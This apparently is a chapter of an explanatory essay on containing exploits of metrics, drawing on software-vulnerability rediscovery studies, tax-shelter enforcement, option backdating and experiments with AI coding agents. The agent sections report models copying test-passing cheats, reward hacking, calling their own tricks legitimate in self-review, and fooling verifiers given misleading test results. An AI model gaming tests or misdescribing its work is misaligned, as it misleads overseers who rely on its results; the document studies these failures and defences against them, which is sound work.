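When users of an exploit share a fixed reward, adoption stops once an extra user's share would no longer cover the cost. Suppose 40 of 200 suppliers deserve a top rating, and the other 160 could get one with an exploit that costs $2,000 to use. The suppliers who use it equally split $160,000 in extra work. Adoption stops at 80 suppliers, half of those who could use the exploit, because each then receives just enough to cover the cost. By then, the rating has lost most of its value, because only a third of the 120 top-rated suppliers deserve it.

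## Does containing the first discoverers slow the spread?

An authority that notices an exploit early can try to contain it by stopping the first users or hiding what they found. The value of the resulting delay depends on how fast use is growing and how easily someone else could find the same exploit.

### The delay that removal buys

Suppose ten of the 200 suppliers are moving their promised dates, their number doubles every six months, and the manufacturer catches nine of them. The remaining one becomes two after six months, four after a year and eight after 18 months. The number is back to ten after about 20 months, and from then on it grows as it would have if nobody had been caught, but 20 months later.

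Removing a share *r* of the users delays an exploit's spread by log₂[1/(1 − *r*)] doubling times. The delay is one doubling time if half the users are removed, 3.3 if 90% are and 6.6 if 99% are. Going from 90% to 99% therefore adds as much delay as removing the first 90%, but the last users are usually the hardest to find.

Richardson and colleagues estimated that the number of suspected paper-mill products doubles every 18 months, so removing nine-tenths of that trade would set it back about five years. If use of an exploit doubles every hour, removing nine-tenths of it would delay the spread by about three hours and 20 minutes, which may be less time than it takes to identify the users.

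This calculation assumes that new users learn only from existing ones. In the adoption model, where people can also find the exploit for themselves, removing users delays the spread less. With a copying rate *q* of 1 and a rediscovery rate *p* of 0.01, the adoption share reaches 10% after 2.5 periods. If an authority then stops nine in ten users, the share falls to 1%, its level after 0.7 periods. This sets the spread back 1.8 periods, compared with 2.3 under the doubling rule.

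Acting when the share is 1% delays the spread even less, by about 0.6 periods, because rediscovery soon replaces the few users who stopped. Removal also can't set the spread back past its starting point. Acting early may still be better, because there are fewer users to catch and the metric has lost less of its meaning.

### Slowing discovery or slowing copying

Containment can also change how quickly new users appear. Making a flaw harder to notice lowers *p*, and hiding successful users' methods lowers *q*. The table compares the effects of cutting rediscovery to a tenth and cutting copying by half.

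| | Periods to reach 1% | Periods to reach 50% | Periods from 1% to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No containment (*p* = 0.01, *q* = 1) | 0.7 | 4.6 | 3.9 |
| Rediscovery cut tenfold (*p* = 0.001) | 2.4 | 6.9 | 4.5 |
| Copying halved (*q* = 0.5) | 0.8 | 7.7 | 6.9 |

Cutting rediscovery tenfold mostly delays the start of the spread. It adds 2.3 periods, and a second tenfold cut would add another 2.3. Halving the copying rate barely affects the start but slows the spread after that, so an examiner has much longer to notice the exploit while it is still uncommon. Halving the copying rate again would raise the time to half adoption from 7.7 periods to 12.7.

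The better measure in practice depends on what the authority controls. The manufacturer can't stop dispatchers from talking over lunch, but it could hide the edit button in its rating system. A company that runs AI agents has unusually direct control over copying, because it can decide which agents see one another's work.

### When containment ends the spread

A single round of removals only delays an exploit, unless it reaches every user and nobody finds the exploit again. Continuous enforcement can do more. Suppose an authority keeps catching users, who then stop but may start again later. If it catches them at a rate *d*, the adoption share changes at the rate

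(*p* + *qx*)(1 − *x*) − *dx*.

The share settles where this expression equals zero. With *q* = 1, it settles at these levels:

| Average time before a user is caught | Final share if nobody rediscovers the exploit | Final share if *p* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Two periods | 50% | 51% |
| One period | 0% | 10% |
| Half a period | 0% | 1% |

While the exploit is rare, each user leads about one other person to adopt it per period. If the authority catches each user after half a period, each passes it on to an average of half a person. Each discovery then produces about two users in total (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ...), including the discoverer, before the chain dies out. The exploit then disappears unless people rediscover it. If they keep doing so, new chains keep starting, and the authority has to continue enforcement indefinitely to keep the exploit rare.

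The effect of speeding up enforcement depends on how fast it already is. Catching users after one period instead of two cuts the final share using the exploit from about half to a tenth. An authority that catches users slightly too slowly may see little result and give up just before its efforts would have worked.

A delay can also be enough if the exploit has an expiry date. If the manufacturer plans to replace its rating system in a year, a 20-month delay means most suppliers never get the chance to copy the trick.

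### How often others find the same flaw

The best figures on rediscovery come from software security. A vulnerability is a flaw that can let an outsider interfere with a computer, and researchers who find one must decide whether to report it. Governments sometimes keep vulnerabilities secret to use them for spying, which is safer if nobody else is likely to find the same ones. Vulnerabilities aren't exploits of a metric, but for both we need to know how likely others are to find what the first discoverer found.

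*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) studied more than 200 exploits for secret vulnerabilities that a private research group collected between 2002 and 2016. For a stockpile of this kind, outsiders typically discovered and disclosed 5.8% of the vulnerabilities within a year, and less than 1% within 90 days. With all 14 years treated as one interval, the figure was 40%. An exploit lasted 6.9 years on average, though a quarter lasted less than about 18 months.

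Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, found higher rates of rediscovery among 2,679 vulnerabilities reported to the makers of four widely used programs. They counted a rediscovery when a second party independently reported the same flaw. The overall rate was 12.7%, with a range from 3.5% for the encryption library OpenSSL to 21.9% for the Android operating system. Three months after the first report, the rate was 9.5% for the Chrome browser and 20.2% for Android, at least ten times the 90-day figure from Ablon and Bogart.

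Much of the difference probably arises because the studies counted different kinds of flaws. The private group collected vulnerabilities that its customers could use in secret operations, while the software makers received reports of all kinds. Ablon and Bogart suggest that private and public researchers look for different flaws and use different methods. Someone studying code by hand tends to find different flaws than someone using an automatic tool that feeds a program random data until it crashes. Two people running similar tools will often find the same flaws, and Herr and colleagues count these as rediscoveries.

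The private collection was also small. Herr and colleagues note that usable dates may have been available for only about 127 of its vulnerabilities, or nine a year, and outsiders can't check the data. But Herr and colleagues' own rediscovery rates are too low, for two reasons. They could observe rediscovery only between the first report and the release of a fix, because people have little reason to report a flaw that is already public. They also couldn't count criminals who found a flaw and kept quiet.

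Poor records hide rediscoveries as well. Two groups found the Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL within days of each other after it had gone unnoticed for years, but OpenSSL's records credit only one of them. Records can also overcount rediscoveries, because some people report the same flaw under several names in the hope of extra rewards.

More than 60% of the rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the first report. Some of the later finders may have had a hint. Herr and colleagues point out that anyone following well-known researchers can see which programs they are finding flaws in and start looking there too. Hiding a discoverer's method may not be enough if others can tell where the discoverer was looking.

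These rates suggest that containing the first discoverer of a well-hidden flaw can delay its spread by months or years. But many exploits of a metric take much less skill to find. At Bugcrowd, a company that organizes rewards for reporting flaws, 16.9% of the most severe vulnerabilities received a second report, compared with 28.1% of those one level down. Less severe flaws may also be easier to find. Moving a delivery date needs no technical knowledge, so the rediscovery rate for a trick like Alder's is probably higher still.

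The number of people looking for a flaw also matters. Suppose the chance that at least one of 1,000 searchers finds it within a year is 12.7%. Each searcher's chance is about 1 in 7,400. But with a million searchers, about 136 would find it, and stopping the first finder would make almost no difference.

### Why copies of one AI model may rediscover faster

If the manufacturer stops its most inventive supplier, the other 199 may never think of the trick. But AI agents running on the same model share a way of reasoning, so after a company stops the first one to find an exploit, the others are just as likely to find it, provided they have the same task and instructions.

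Vaid's experiments give some idea of how often agents discover an exploit on their own. A third of the agents in teams cheated in the first round, when they had nothing to copy. At that rate, a team of 16 would contain about five discoverers, and stopping one would leave four. In a later experiment where agents also began with an empty record, only 2 of 314 cheated. Even at that rate, 1,000 agents would include about six discoverers.

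The cheat in these experiments was simple, so agents would presumably rediscover a more difficult exploit less often. A thousand copies of a model won't find an exploit that is beyond the model's ability, though one of a thousand different people might. A discovery by one agent is therefore a stronger warning than a discovery by one person, because it shows that every copy is able to find the exploit. Vaid didn't compare copies of one model with a mixed group, so the size of this difference is unknown.

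Deleting what agents have written doesn't remove their tendency to write it again, as the new boards on OpenAI's rebuilt message service showed.

### Rejections, reviewers and warnings

Vaid also tested several ways to contain a cheat once other agents could see it. The table shows the share of agents that cheated with and without each measure. The agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, except in the second row, where they ran on GPT-4.1.

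| Measure | Cheated without it | Cheated with it |
|---|---|---|
| A line saying that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance | 96% | 68% |
| A heading saying that the team record was only for information | 86% | 80% |
| An honest agent's note in the record, above its own code | 96% | 93% |
| An honest agent's warning in the team chat, with the cheat unlabeled | 64% | 21% |
| One warning in a team of six with one cheater | 76% | 15% |
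| Two warnings in the same kind of team | 76% | 2.5% |
| Warnings from honest agents in networks of 256, after three rounds | 30% | 12% |

Most agents copied a cheat even when the record labeled it rejected. A rejected cheat still shows how to pass the visible tests, which were the same for every agent. Reversing an earlier acceptance discouraged about three in ten of the agents that would otherwise have copied the cheat, but two-thirds of all agents still copied it.

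In another experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and accepted only 1 of 172 cheats. Then 172 workers each saw one of these cheats in the record, along with the reviewer's decision, and 59 of them (34%) cheated. The reviewer and the workers were copies of the same model, so the workers could probably have recognized the code as a cheat if asked to judge it.

The reviewer may still have protected the metric. If it had judged the workers' cheats as strictly as it judged the first ones, it would have accepted fewer than one of the 59 on average. A third of the workers would have wasted their effort, but an accepted submission would still have been a fairly good sign of honest work. An exploit can therefore spread among workers with little damage to the score, as long as the final check keeps rejecting it.

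It is harder to say how much the rejections reduced copying. The 34% rate is far below the 96% rate at which agents copied accepted cheats in other experiments, but those experiments differed in other ways too. Agents working alone under the usual instructions cheated only 7% of the time, which suggests that the cheat still had considerable influence after being rejected.

**Warnings.** A chat message from a colleague that named the faulty test and repeated the rule worked much better. After reading it, 20% of agents cheated when the record did not yet show whether the cheat had been accepted, compared with 82% when the record already showed that it had. Agents in the second group usually acted on the recorded result rather than the colleague's warning that the cheat broke the rules.

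Where a warning appears may also matter. An honest agent's note in the record had almost no effect, but that record labeled the cheat accepted, so the note had the same disadvantage as a late warning. Vaid later compared warnings in the record with warnings in chat, and the clearest reductions came from chat messages sent before any cheat was accepted.

In the large networks, where nobody's work had an accepted label, warnings from the planted honest agents held cheating to about the level at which the silent networks had started. This is a good result for containment, but it took warnings from a quarter of the agents, and each figure covers only about four networks.

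Vaid didn't test the most obvious measure, deleting a rejected cheat from the record before anyone else reads it. The other experiments suggest that deletion would help, since only 4% of team agents cheated when the record contained nothing but honest work. It wouldn't remove the reason to look for a cheat, though, because agents that see honest code fail sometimes look for another way to pass.

Deletion would also come too late for agents that had already read the cheat. Those agents often cheated on their next problem too, but a fresh agent working from their notes cheated only slightly more than usual. A company could therefore delete the cheat and restart the agents that had seen it, which isn't possible with people.

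### Does punishing one user deter others?

Stopping an early user may also help by making others who hear about it more cautious. When enforcement changes the behavior of taxpayers it didn't target, the IRS calls this the "general indirect effect." This effect is hard to measure because tax offices usually concentrate on places where people are already behaving differently.

Boning, Guyton and colleagues (2020) avoided this problem in *Heard it through the Grapevine*, which reports the payroll tax experiment that Battaglini and colleagues described. They randomly assigned 12,172 firms to receive a visit, a letter or no contact, then followed both these firms and others connected to them.

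Visited firms paid an average of $3,686 more in the following quarter and were still paying $1,652 more a year after the visit. Letters didn't raise average payments. They slightly increased the share of firms that paid anything, but only for one quarter.

Each firm shared its tax preparer with 23 other firms on average. For every link to a visited firm, these other clients paid this much more:

| Quarters after the visit | Extra tax from the visited firm | Extra tax from each other client |
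|---|---|---|
| One | $3,686 | $86 |
| Two | $2,726 | $52 |
| Three | $2,169 | $156 |
| Four | $1,652 | $243 |

Over the year, a visited firm paid about $10,200 more and the 23 other clients together paid about $12,300 more, so more than half of the extra money came from firms that no officer had visited. The total is uncertain because chance could explain the figures for the first two quarters, but the fourth-quarter figure is much more certain.

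The delay fits the idea that preparers passed on the news, since many firms speak to their preparer only occasionally. Battaglini and colleagues described an increase in the quarter right after the visits, probably because they relied on an earlier version of the study. Boning and colleagues found no clear increase in total payments among firms on the same postal route, or among clients of the same tax preparation company who used different preparers. News of enforcement seems to have traveled through individual preparers rather than through the neighborhood.

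Letters can also affect firms that don't receive them when two firms' reports have to match. In Uganda, the seller and the buyer both report each sale for value-added tax, so the tax authority can see when their figures differ. Almunia, Henning and colleagues (2025) found in *Firm Networks and Tax Compliance* that letters about these differences led firms to correct 23.8% of them, fourteen times the rate without letters. Sellers made most of the corrections, even when only buyers received the letters. But these sellers had reason to think the authority was looking at their own sales, so their situation was closer to being warned than to hearing that a stranger got caught.

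Neither study involved an exploit that one firm had learned from another. The American firms were late in paying money they owed, and an officer's visit mainly reminded them of their duties. The results still fit the Italian evidence that advisers can spread caution.

AI agents responded less to the news that a colleague had been punished. In Vaid's experiment, agents read that a cheat's acceptance had been reversed and the cheating agent penalized, but 68% of them copied the cheat. Unlike a firm that hears about a tax visit, which can lose money if it is next, these agents had no such stake, and the record still showed them code that would pass the tests. Because the experiment combined the penalty with the reversal, the effect of punishment alone is unknown.

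### Secrecy or publicity

Punishment deters others only if they hear about it, and they may then hear about the exploit too. An authority that finds an exploit therefore has to decide how much to make public.

The case for secrecy is strongest when an exploit is hard to find and easy to copy. At the Nomad bridge, people copied the first attack within hours, and publishing the method sooner would have started the copying earlier. But secrecy can't last long in such a case, because every use of the exploit is public. It works better for exploits that leave no visible trace, such as an edit inside a supplier's own account.

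Ablon and Bogart describe a similar argument about software. If outsiders rarely find the same flaws, publishing one protects few people, because either the flaw was unlikely to harm them or an attacker could use another. Publication can also expose people before they have protected themselves, and Herr and colleagues note that many users and organizations wait months to install a fix.

Even a small chance of rediscovery may be too large if the harm would be severe, which Ablon and Bogart present as the main argument for disclosure. The chance also adds up over many flaws, so a policy of silence that looks safe for one flaw may look reckless for a large collection. Herr and colleagues give the example of 287 serious Android vulnerabilities recorded in 2016. At a rediscovery rate of 6%, other parties would find about 17 of them, but at the 21.9% rate that Herr and colleagues measured, they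 would find 63.

The software debate applies only partly to metrics. Governments often hide a vulnerability so that they can use it, but an authority hides an exploit to keep anyone from using it. The authority also often runs the metric, so it can start fixing the flaw without telling the public. But people who rely on the score need to know it has become less reliable. If the manufacturer keeps quiet about the date trick, its own purchasing managers will keep giving contracts to late suppliers with perfect ratings.

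Publicity can also speed up a repair, by making the problem embarrassing or bringing in people who can help. Suppose the manufacturer would take six periods to fix its rating system if it kept quiet and two if it announced the problem, but the announcement would triple the rate of copying. In the adoption model with *p* = 0.01, 81% of suppliers would be using the trick by the time the quiet repair was ready, compared with 58% for the public repair. If the announcement tripled copying without speeding up the repair, nearly all suppliers would be using the trick by the time the repair was ready.

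As a rough rule, publicity is better in this model if it speeds up the repair by at least as much as it speeds up copying. The rule leaves out people who adopt the exploit straight from the announcement, and there could be many of them if the announcement explains how the exploit works.

An authority can reduce that risk by publishing a warning without the method. Vaid's honest agents did something like this. Their messages identified the faulty test and the rule but gave no instructions for cheating. The method was already visible in the team record, however, so readers could learn little more from the warnings. Where people don't yet know the method, naming the weak part of a metric may prompt some of them to look for it.

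Secrecy also has a drawback that doesn't depend on how the exploit spreads. Goodhart observed that authorities may go easy on manipulation that helps them meet their own targets. Keeping an exploit quiet to prevent copying can be sensible, but outsiders can't tell whether that is the motive or whether the authority wants to keep its flattering scores. A fixed deadline for publication, or an early report to someone outside the authority, would make the two motives easier to tell apart.

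## What do action against sellers and repair of the metric achieve?

Suppose an adviser has sold an exploit to 100 clients, and a case against the adviser takes as much work as cases against 20 clients. For the same work, the authority can either stop 20 clients from using the exploit, or end the adviser's sales to new clients and get a client list it can use to reach all 100.

This advantage disappears if another seller can take over cheaply. The consultant who worked out an exploit for the suppliers needed 30 sales to recover the cost, which takes seven and a half months at four sales a month. A rival who already knows the method, spends $5,000 on setting up a company and makes the same $2,000 on each sale needs three sales, which takes less than a month. If the authority closes each seller after six months, the consultant loses money but the rival makes a profit. New sellers will keep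 appearing as long as they can earn more than their starting costs before the authority stops them.

An authority can therefore act faster or make it harder for sellers to start. Repairing the metric makes it harder to start, because the next seller has to find a new exploit. Retracting a fake paper does neither, which may help explain why paper mills have kept growing even as retractions have increased.

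### Listing a tax shelter

The IRS lists a transaction by publishing a description of a deal it considers abusive, and taxpayers who have used the deal must report it. Its September 2000 notice covered KPMG's BLIPS shelter and similar shelters from other sellers, known together as Son of BOSS. KPMG stopped selling BLIPS after the notice, so listing can end sales of a product quickly.

Listing did much less to stop the seller. More than a year later, KPMG was still marketing SC2, its charity product. In 2005 the firm admitted wrongdoing over its shelters and agreed to pay $456 million.

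In 2004 the IRS offered a settlement to people who had used Son of BOSS shelters. They had to give up the entire claimed loss and, unless they had already disclosed the deal, pay a penalty of 10% or 20%. By March 2005 the IRS had collected more than $3.2 billion from 1,165 taxpayers, or about $2.7 million each. But the settlement came more than three years after the notice, and the amount collected doesn't show how many new shelters the notice prevented.

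### Disclosure and penalties in Britain

Since 2004, British promoters have had to tell the tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), about many of the avoidance schemes they sell. HMRC has since gained powers to issue notices ordering promoters to stop selling a scheme, penalise people who enable avoidance, and publish details of suspected avoidance schemes (HMRC, 2024).

The tax lost to these schemes has fallen substantially. *HMRC turns the screw on tax scheme promoters* (Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales, 2025) reports that HMRC put the loss from schemes sold to individuals at £1.5 billion in 2005–06. HMRC's *Use of marketed tax avoidance schemes in the UK (2020 to 2021)* gives a loss of about £0.4 billion for 2020–21. In 2025 a government consultation put the loss from schemes sold to individuals at £0.5 billion, and a few months later Lewis (2025) reported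 a new official estimate of about £0.2 billion a year. The last two figures appeared too close together to show a collapse in the trade, and the difference may come from a later tax year, a revised estimate or both.

The disclosure rules may not account for the whole fall. The £1.5 billion estimate is for a year when the rules were already in force, so these figures can't show how much disclosure achieved at first. Tax Research UK's *HMRC's failure* (2012), a critical blog post that cites the National Audit Office, reported that the number of schemes in use was still rising eight years after disclosure began. The amount of tax lost could still have fallen if the schemes were becoming smaller, but the rising count suggests that disclosure alone was not enough to drive promoters out.

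The number of users peaked even later, in 2017–18, according to ICAEW's *HMRC releases tax avoidance scheme summary*. By 2020–21 it had fallen to about 31,000 individuals and 1,000 employers.

The direct effect of later penalties doesn't explain the decline well either. A 2017 law introduced fines for people who enable abusive tax arrangements. TaxWatch (2025), a British group that scrutinizes tax enforcement, found that HMRC imposed fewer than five of these fines, and possibly none, in each year from 2020–21 to 2023–24. The threat of a fine could have deterred some advisers, but few would have known anyone who had paid one. The Finance Act 2021, which let HMRC act against promoters sooner, came too late to explain the drop to £0.4 billion in 2020–21.

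Disclosure may have helped mainly by making other measures possible. A 2014 law, for example, let HMRC demand the disputed tax from users of disclosed schemes before a court had ruled. Users could no longer keep the money during years of argument, which had been one of the main attractions of a doubtful scheme. HMRC could not have used this power so widely without knowing which schemes existed. HMRC's *Use of marketed tax avoidance schemes in the UK (2019 to 2020)* describes how the department also ran campaigns to warn possible users and contacted people who seemed to have joined a scheme. Because so many measures overlapped, nobody can say how much of the fall each one caused.

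### How British promoters adapted

In 2020–21 HMRC believed that 20 to 30 promoters were behind most of the schemes on sale. Promoters look like ideal targets because there were about 31,000 individual users, or more than 1,000 for each promoter. ICAEW still put the number of active promoters at 20 to 30 in 2025, and Lewis quotes HMRC's estimate of "about 20ish", some of them linked to each other. Either the same promoters survived several years of enforcement or new ones replaced them.

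The schemes have also changed, and most now disguise pay as something taxed more lightly and target contractors and agency workers. They usually run through umbrella companies, which employ these workers on paper and handle their wages. HMRC estimated that 70 to 80 umbrella companies were involved in 2020–21. An umbrella company can put a whole group of workers into a scheme at once. ICAEW's *Closing in on promoters of tax avoidance* (2025) notes that the workers are often low-paid and may not know they are in an avoidance scheme.

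If individuals accounted for the whole £0.4 billion, they avoided an average of about £13,000 each, whereas each BLIPS buyer cost the US government about $8 million. A trade that serves thousands of small clients does less damage per client, but it is harder to stop by warning them, because many never chose to use an exploit.

HMRC has responded by acting against the people behind the companies. It has announced the first notices ordering an individual rather than a company to stop promoting schemes. A notice that binds only a company does little if the people behind it can register another. In September 2025 HMRC also publicly named a barrister who, in its view, had designed four schemes and written contract templates that were essential to them. Acting against the designer of a template is more useful than acting against any one company that uses it, provided that nobody else can write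 a replacement as easily.

### A two-day deadline for stock options

US regulators reduced the backdating of stock options without first having to identify the firms responsible. Backdating depends on hindsight, and reporting rules used to give executives plenty of time to see how the share price moved. They could often wait until 45 days after the end of the company's financial year to report a grant, so a grant made in early January could stay unreported for more than 13 months.

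The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 shortened the wait to two business days. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2002), which regulates US stock markets, applied the new deadline from August 29 of that year.

Heron and Lie (2009), in *What Fraction of Stock Option Grants to Top Executives Have Been Backdated*, estimated how many grants firms had manipulated before and after the deadline. They compared each company's share returns in the 20 trading days after a grant with those in the 20 days before. If nobody chose the date with hindsight, shares should do worse after the grant than before it about half the time. They assumed that shares always did better after a manipulated grant. If a fraction *p* of grants are manipulated, shares therefore do worse after a fraction *q* = (1 − *p*)/2 of all grants, so *p* = 1 − 2*q*. For example, if shares do worse after 38.5% of grants, an estimated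 23% were manipulated.

The main results cover grants with an exercise price equal to the market price and no fixed annual date, because firms had both a reason and the opportunity to backdate them.

| Grants | Number | Estimated share manipulated |
|---|---|---|
| Before the two-day rule | 13,828 | 23.0% |
| After the rule, all | 6,494 | 10.0% |
| After the rule, reported on time | 5,002 | 7.0% |
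| After the rule, reported late | 1,492 | 19.9% |

Manipulation fell by more than half after the rule, but among grants reported late it remained almost as common as before. These grants made up less than a quarter of all grants after the rule but nearly half of the estimated manipulation. Compliance improved over time, with executives reporting 66% of grants on time in the last four months of 2002 and 87% in 2005.

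Executives partly chose when to report, so the difference between late and punctual reports doesn't measure the effect of lateness alone. Those who wanted to backdate had a reason to miss the deadline, and those who reported at once may never have considered backdating. Forcing every late reporter to file on time would probably prevent some manipulation but might not bring their rate down to 7%.

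Two days also leave some room for hindsight. An earlier study, *Does backdating explain the stock price pattern around executive stock option grants?* (Heron and Lie, 2006), found no unusual share returns around grants that executives reported within one day. The usual fall before the grant and rise afterwards appeared when they took two days, and was stronger when they took longer. The new rule also reduced the gains among large companies, where the average unusual rise on the day after a grant shrank from 1.26% to 0.27%.

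Executives also came under more scrutiny in 2002, after the collapse of Enron and WorldCom, and the long rise in share prices had ended. Heron and Lie reply that greater scrutiny can't explain why the pattern grew with the reporting delay. This reply isn't conclusive, because executives chose the delay, but the pattern fits the rule better than it fits a general increase in caution. *Stock Options* (Bickley and Shorter, 2008) lists three other rule changes that may have reduced backdating. They came in 2003, December 2004 and December 2006, the last of them after the period that Heron and Lie studied.

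Prosecution can't have caused most of the fall, because the estimates end in 2005 and the SEC's investigations peaked after the press exposed the practice in 2006. By November 2007 the SEC had taken action against seven companies and 26 former executives from 15 firms. Heron and Lie estimate that 29.2% of 7,774 firms, or about 2,270, manipulated at least one grant. Even if the seven companies and the 15 firms were all different, the SEC's cases involved only about 1% of those firms, whereas the deadline applied to all of them from the same day.

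### Reviewing AI agents' code

For AI agents that write code, the equivalent of a new deadline is a check that is harder to fool. Hu and colleagues tested two kinds of review in the setup where a model trained to cheat wrote plans and other models turned them into programs.

In the first test, the model that wrote each program reviewed it before it went to the automated tests. A prompt asked the model whether the program solved the problem or merely exploited the tests, and told it to rewrite the program if necessary. Only the revised version counted. This reduced hacking for every model tested, but most models still produced some hacks.

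In self-review, a model may excuse in its own work what it would condemn elsewhere. Hu and colleagues trained a small model to pass the tests under instructions that called the tricks misaligned, and asked it about the tricks before and after. After training, it could still identify the tricks as cheating in somebody else's program, but when asked about its own program, it often claimed that the trick prevented cheating. The models in the self-review test didn't have this training, so the finding shows a risk but doesn't explain why some of their hacks survived.

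In the second test, a separate model, the verifier, made the decision. It was told to act as a senior engineer and accept or reject a colleague's program, based on whether the program was a correct and legitimate solution. Its instructions didn't describe any tricks. Verifiers blocked most hacks, but most verifiers accepted more of them when also told that all the tests had passed. These were the same tests that the hacks had exploited, so passing them was no evidence that the program worked.

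Hu and colleagues then sent each rejection back to the planner and programmer, or in one version only to the programmer, for another attempt. They paired 13 models as programmers with the same 13 as verifiers and allowed up to four rejections per problem. Every verifier reduced the share of problems that ended with a hack, and several brought it to zero or nearly zero, even though they all received the misleading test result.

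Even verifiers that let through almost no hacks rejected some genuine solutions. Hu and colleagues found this by reading the programs that had passed their stricter check, identifying the genuine solutions, and counting how many of these each verifier had rejected. A wrongly rejected programmer could try again, so the team didn't always lose a solution, but the mistake still used up time and computing power.

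### How good a check has to be

The propagation factor is the multiple by which a small share of hacks grows from one agent to the next. It determines how accurate a verifier must be to stop an exploit from spreading. Hu and colleagues prove that showing the next agent only the programs a verifier accepts multiplies the factor by *a*/*b*, where *a* is the share of hacks the verifier accepts and *b* is the share it accepts of other programs that pass the tests. If the new factor is below 1, an exploit that is still rare becomes rarer.

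Their highest estimate, for Gemini 3.1 Pro on hard problems, was 3.4. To bring that below 1, a verifier must accept hacks less than 29% as often as it accepts other passing programs. The table gives the result for some hypothetical verifiers.

| Hacks accepted | Other programs accepted | New propagation factor |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (no verifier) | 100% | 3.4 |
| 20% | 90% | 0.76 |
| 20% | 50% | 1.36 |
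| 50% | 50% | 3.4 |

The verifiers in the second and third rows catch the same share of hacks, but only the one in the second row stops the spread. Suppose that hacks have risen in one step from 1% of passing programs to 3.4%, or 34 of 1,000. A verifier that accepts 20% of hacks and 90% of the other programs leaves about 7 hacks among 876 programs, or 0.8%. If it accepts only half of the other programs, it leaves 7 hacks among 490, or 1.4%, which is above the original 1%. Rejecting honest programs helps the exploit spread because it raises the share of hacks among the programs that remain.

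Even the verifier in the second row might fail, because the estimate of 3.4 is imprecise. If the true value were 6.3, the top of the confidence interval, the new factor would be 1.4.

The result also depends on hiding rejected programs from the agents. Vaid's agents often copied cheats labeled as rejected in the record, so labeling rejected programs without hiding them would not have the same effect. Hu and colleagues assume that an agent responds to an accepted hack in the same way whether or not a verifier has filtered the examples. That may be too optimistic, because the hacks that get past a verifier are likely to be the best disguised, and Gemini's chains suggest that well-justified hacks are easier to pass on. Hu and colleagues didn't test verifiers in those chains, so this is a prediction.

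### What the remedies cost honest users

Whether a verifier's false rejections are worth accepting depends on how common the exploit is. Suppose a verifier rejects 80% of hacks and 10% of honest work. If 10 of 1,000 programs are hacks, it blocks 8 hacks and 99 honest programs. If 300 are hacks, it blocks 240 hacks and 70 honest programs. Strict checking therefore blocks the most honest work per hack caught when an exploit is still rare and easiest to contain. Reviewing rejected work again would reduce the number of false rejections, but someone would have to fund the reviews.

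The two-day deadline imposed a small burden on many firms that had never backdated an option. Heron and Lie note that the form takes little time to fill in, especially since the SEC introduced a website for it in 2003. Other repairs would have been more disruptive. Bickley and Shorter discuss requiring companies to set the dates of executives' grants in advance, which removes the choice of date that backdating relies on. Heron and Lie estimate that firms manipulated only 0.9% of the grants that fell almost exactly a year after an earlier one, which suggests that fixed dates work. But a company with fixed dates may find it harder to offer options to a new executive who joins mid-year.

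Action against sellers leaves most honest users alone, but it gives the authority more power. The British government's 2025 proposals included criminal offences that don't require proof of intent. In Tax Adviser's *Closing in on promoters of marketed tax avoidance* (2025), the Chartered Institute of Taxation supports firm action against promoters but asks for oversight of how HMRC uses its powers. An adviser who fears prosecution for an honest mistake might refuse to give advice that clients need. That concern is weaker when the rules apply only to mass-marketed schemes, as TaxWatch argues.

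Pursuing users instead of sellers can be harsh on people who didn't understand what they had bought. HMRC warns that most avoidance schemes don't work, and that users can end up owing more than the tax they tried to avoid, on top of the promoter's fees. Billing a low-paid agency worker whose umbrella company arranged everything punishes the wrong person, and the promoter may still keep the fee.

### The search for the next exploit

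A repair also gives people a reason to look for another flaw. KPMG kept replacing its tax shelters with new versions, and British promoters moved into umbrella companies. OpenAI's agents spent days trying to defeat a check that apparently didn't exist, so expecting a stricter test was enough to start them searching.

After the two-day rule, executives could have switched from backdating options to timing them in other ways, such as granting them just before good news. Such timing doesn't need a late report, so it should also show up in grants reported within a day. Heron and Lie estimate that firms manipulated only 0.3% of those grants. The estimate could miss a few cases, and executives who planned such timing may have reported later for other reasons, but there is little sign that it replaced backdating.

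The difference may come from how many versions of the exploit each repair affected. Every version of backdating needs time to look back at share prices, so shortening that time weakened them all. A notice against BLIPS ruled out only one way of creating a paper loss, and promoters could still look for others.

The stricter check that Hu and colleagues used to identify hacks falls somewhere in between. It defeats all three tricks in the study, but it uses the same test cases as the original check, so a program with the expected answers written into it can pass. Two Qwen models learned to write such programs in training. Comparing answers on fresh test cases would catch these programs, but someone would have to write the new cases and keep them from the agents.
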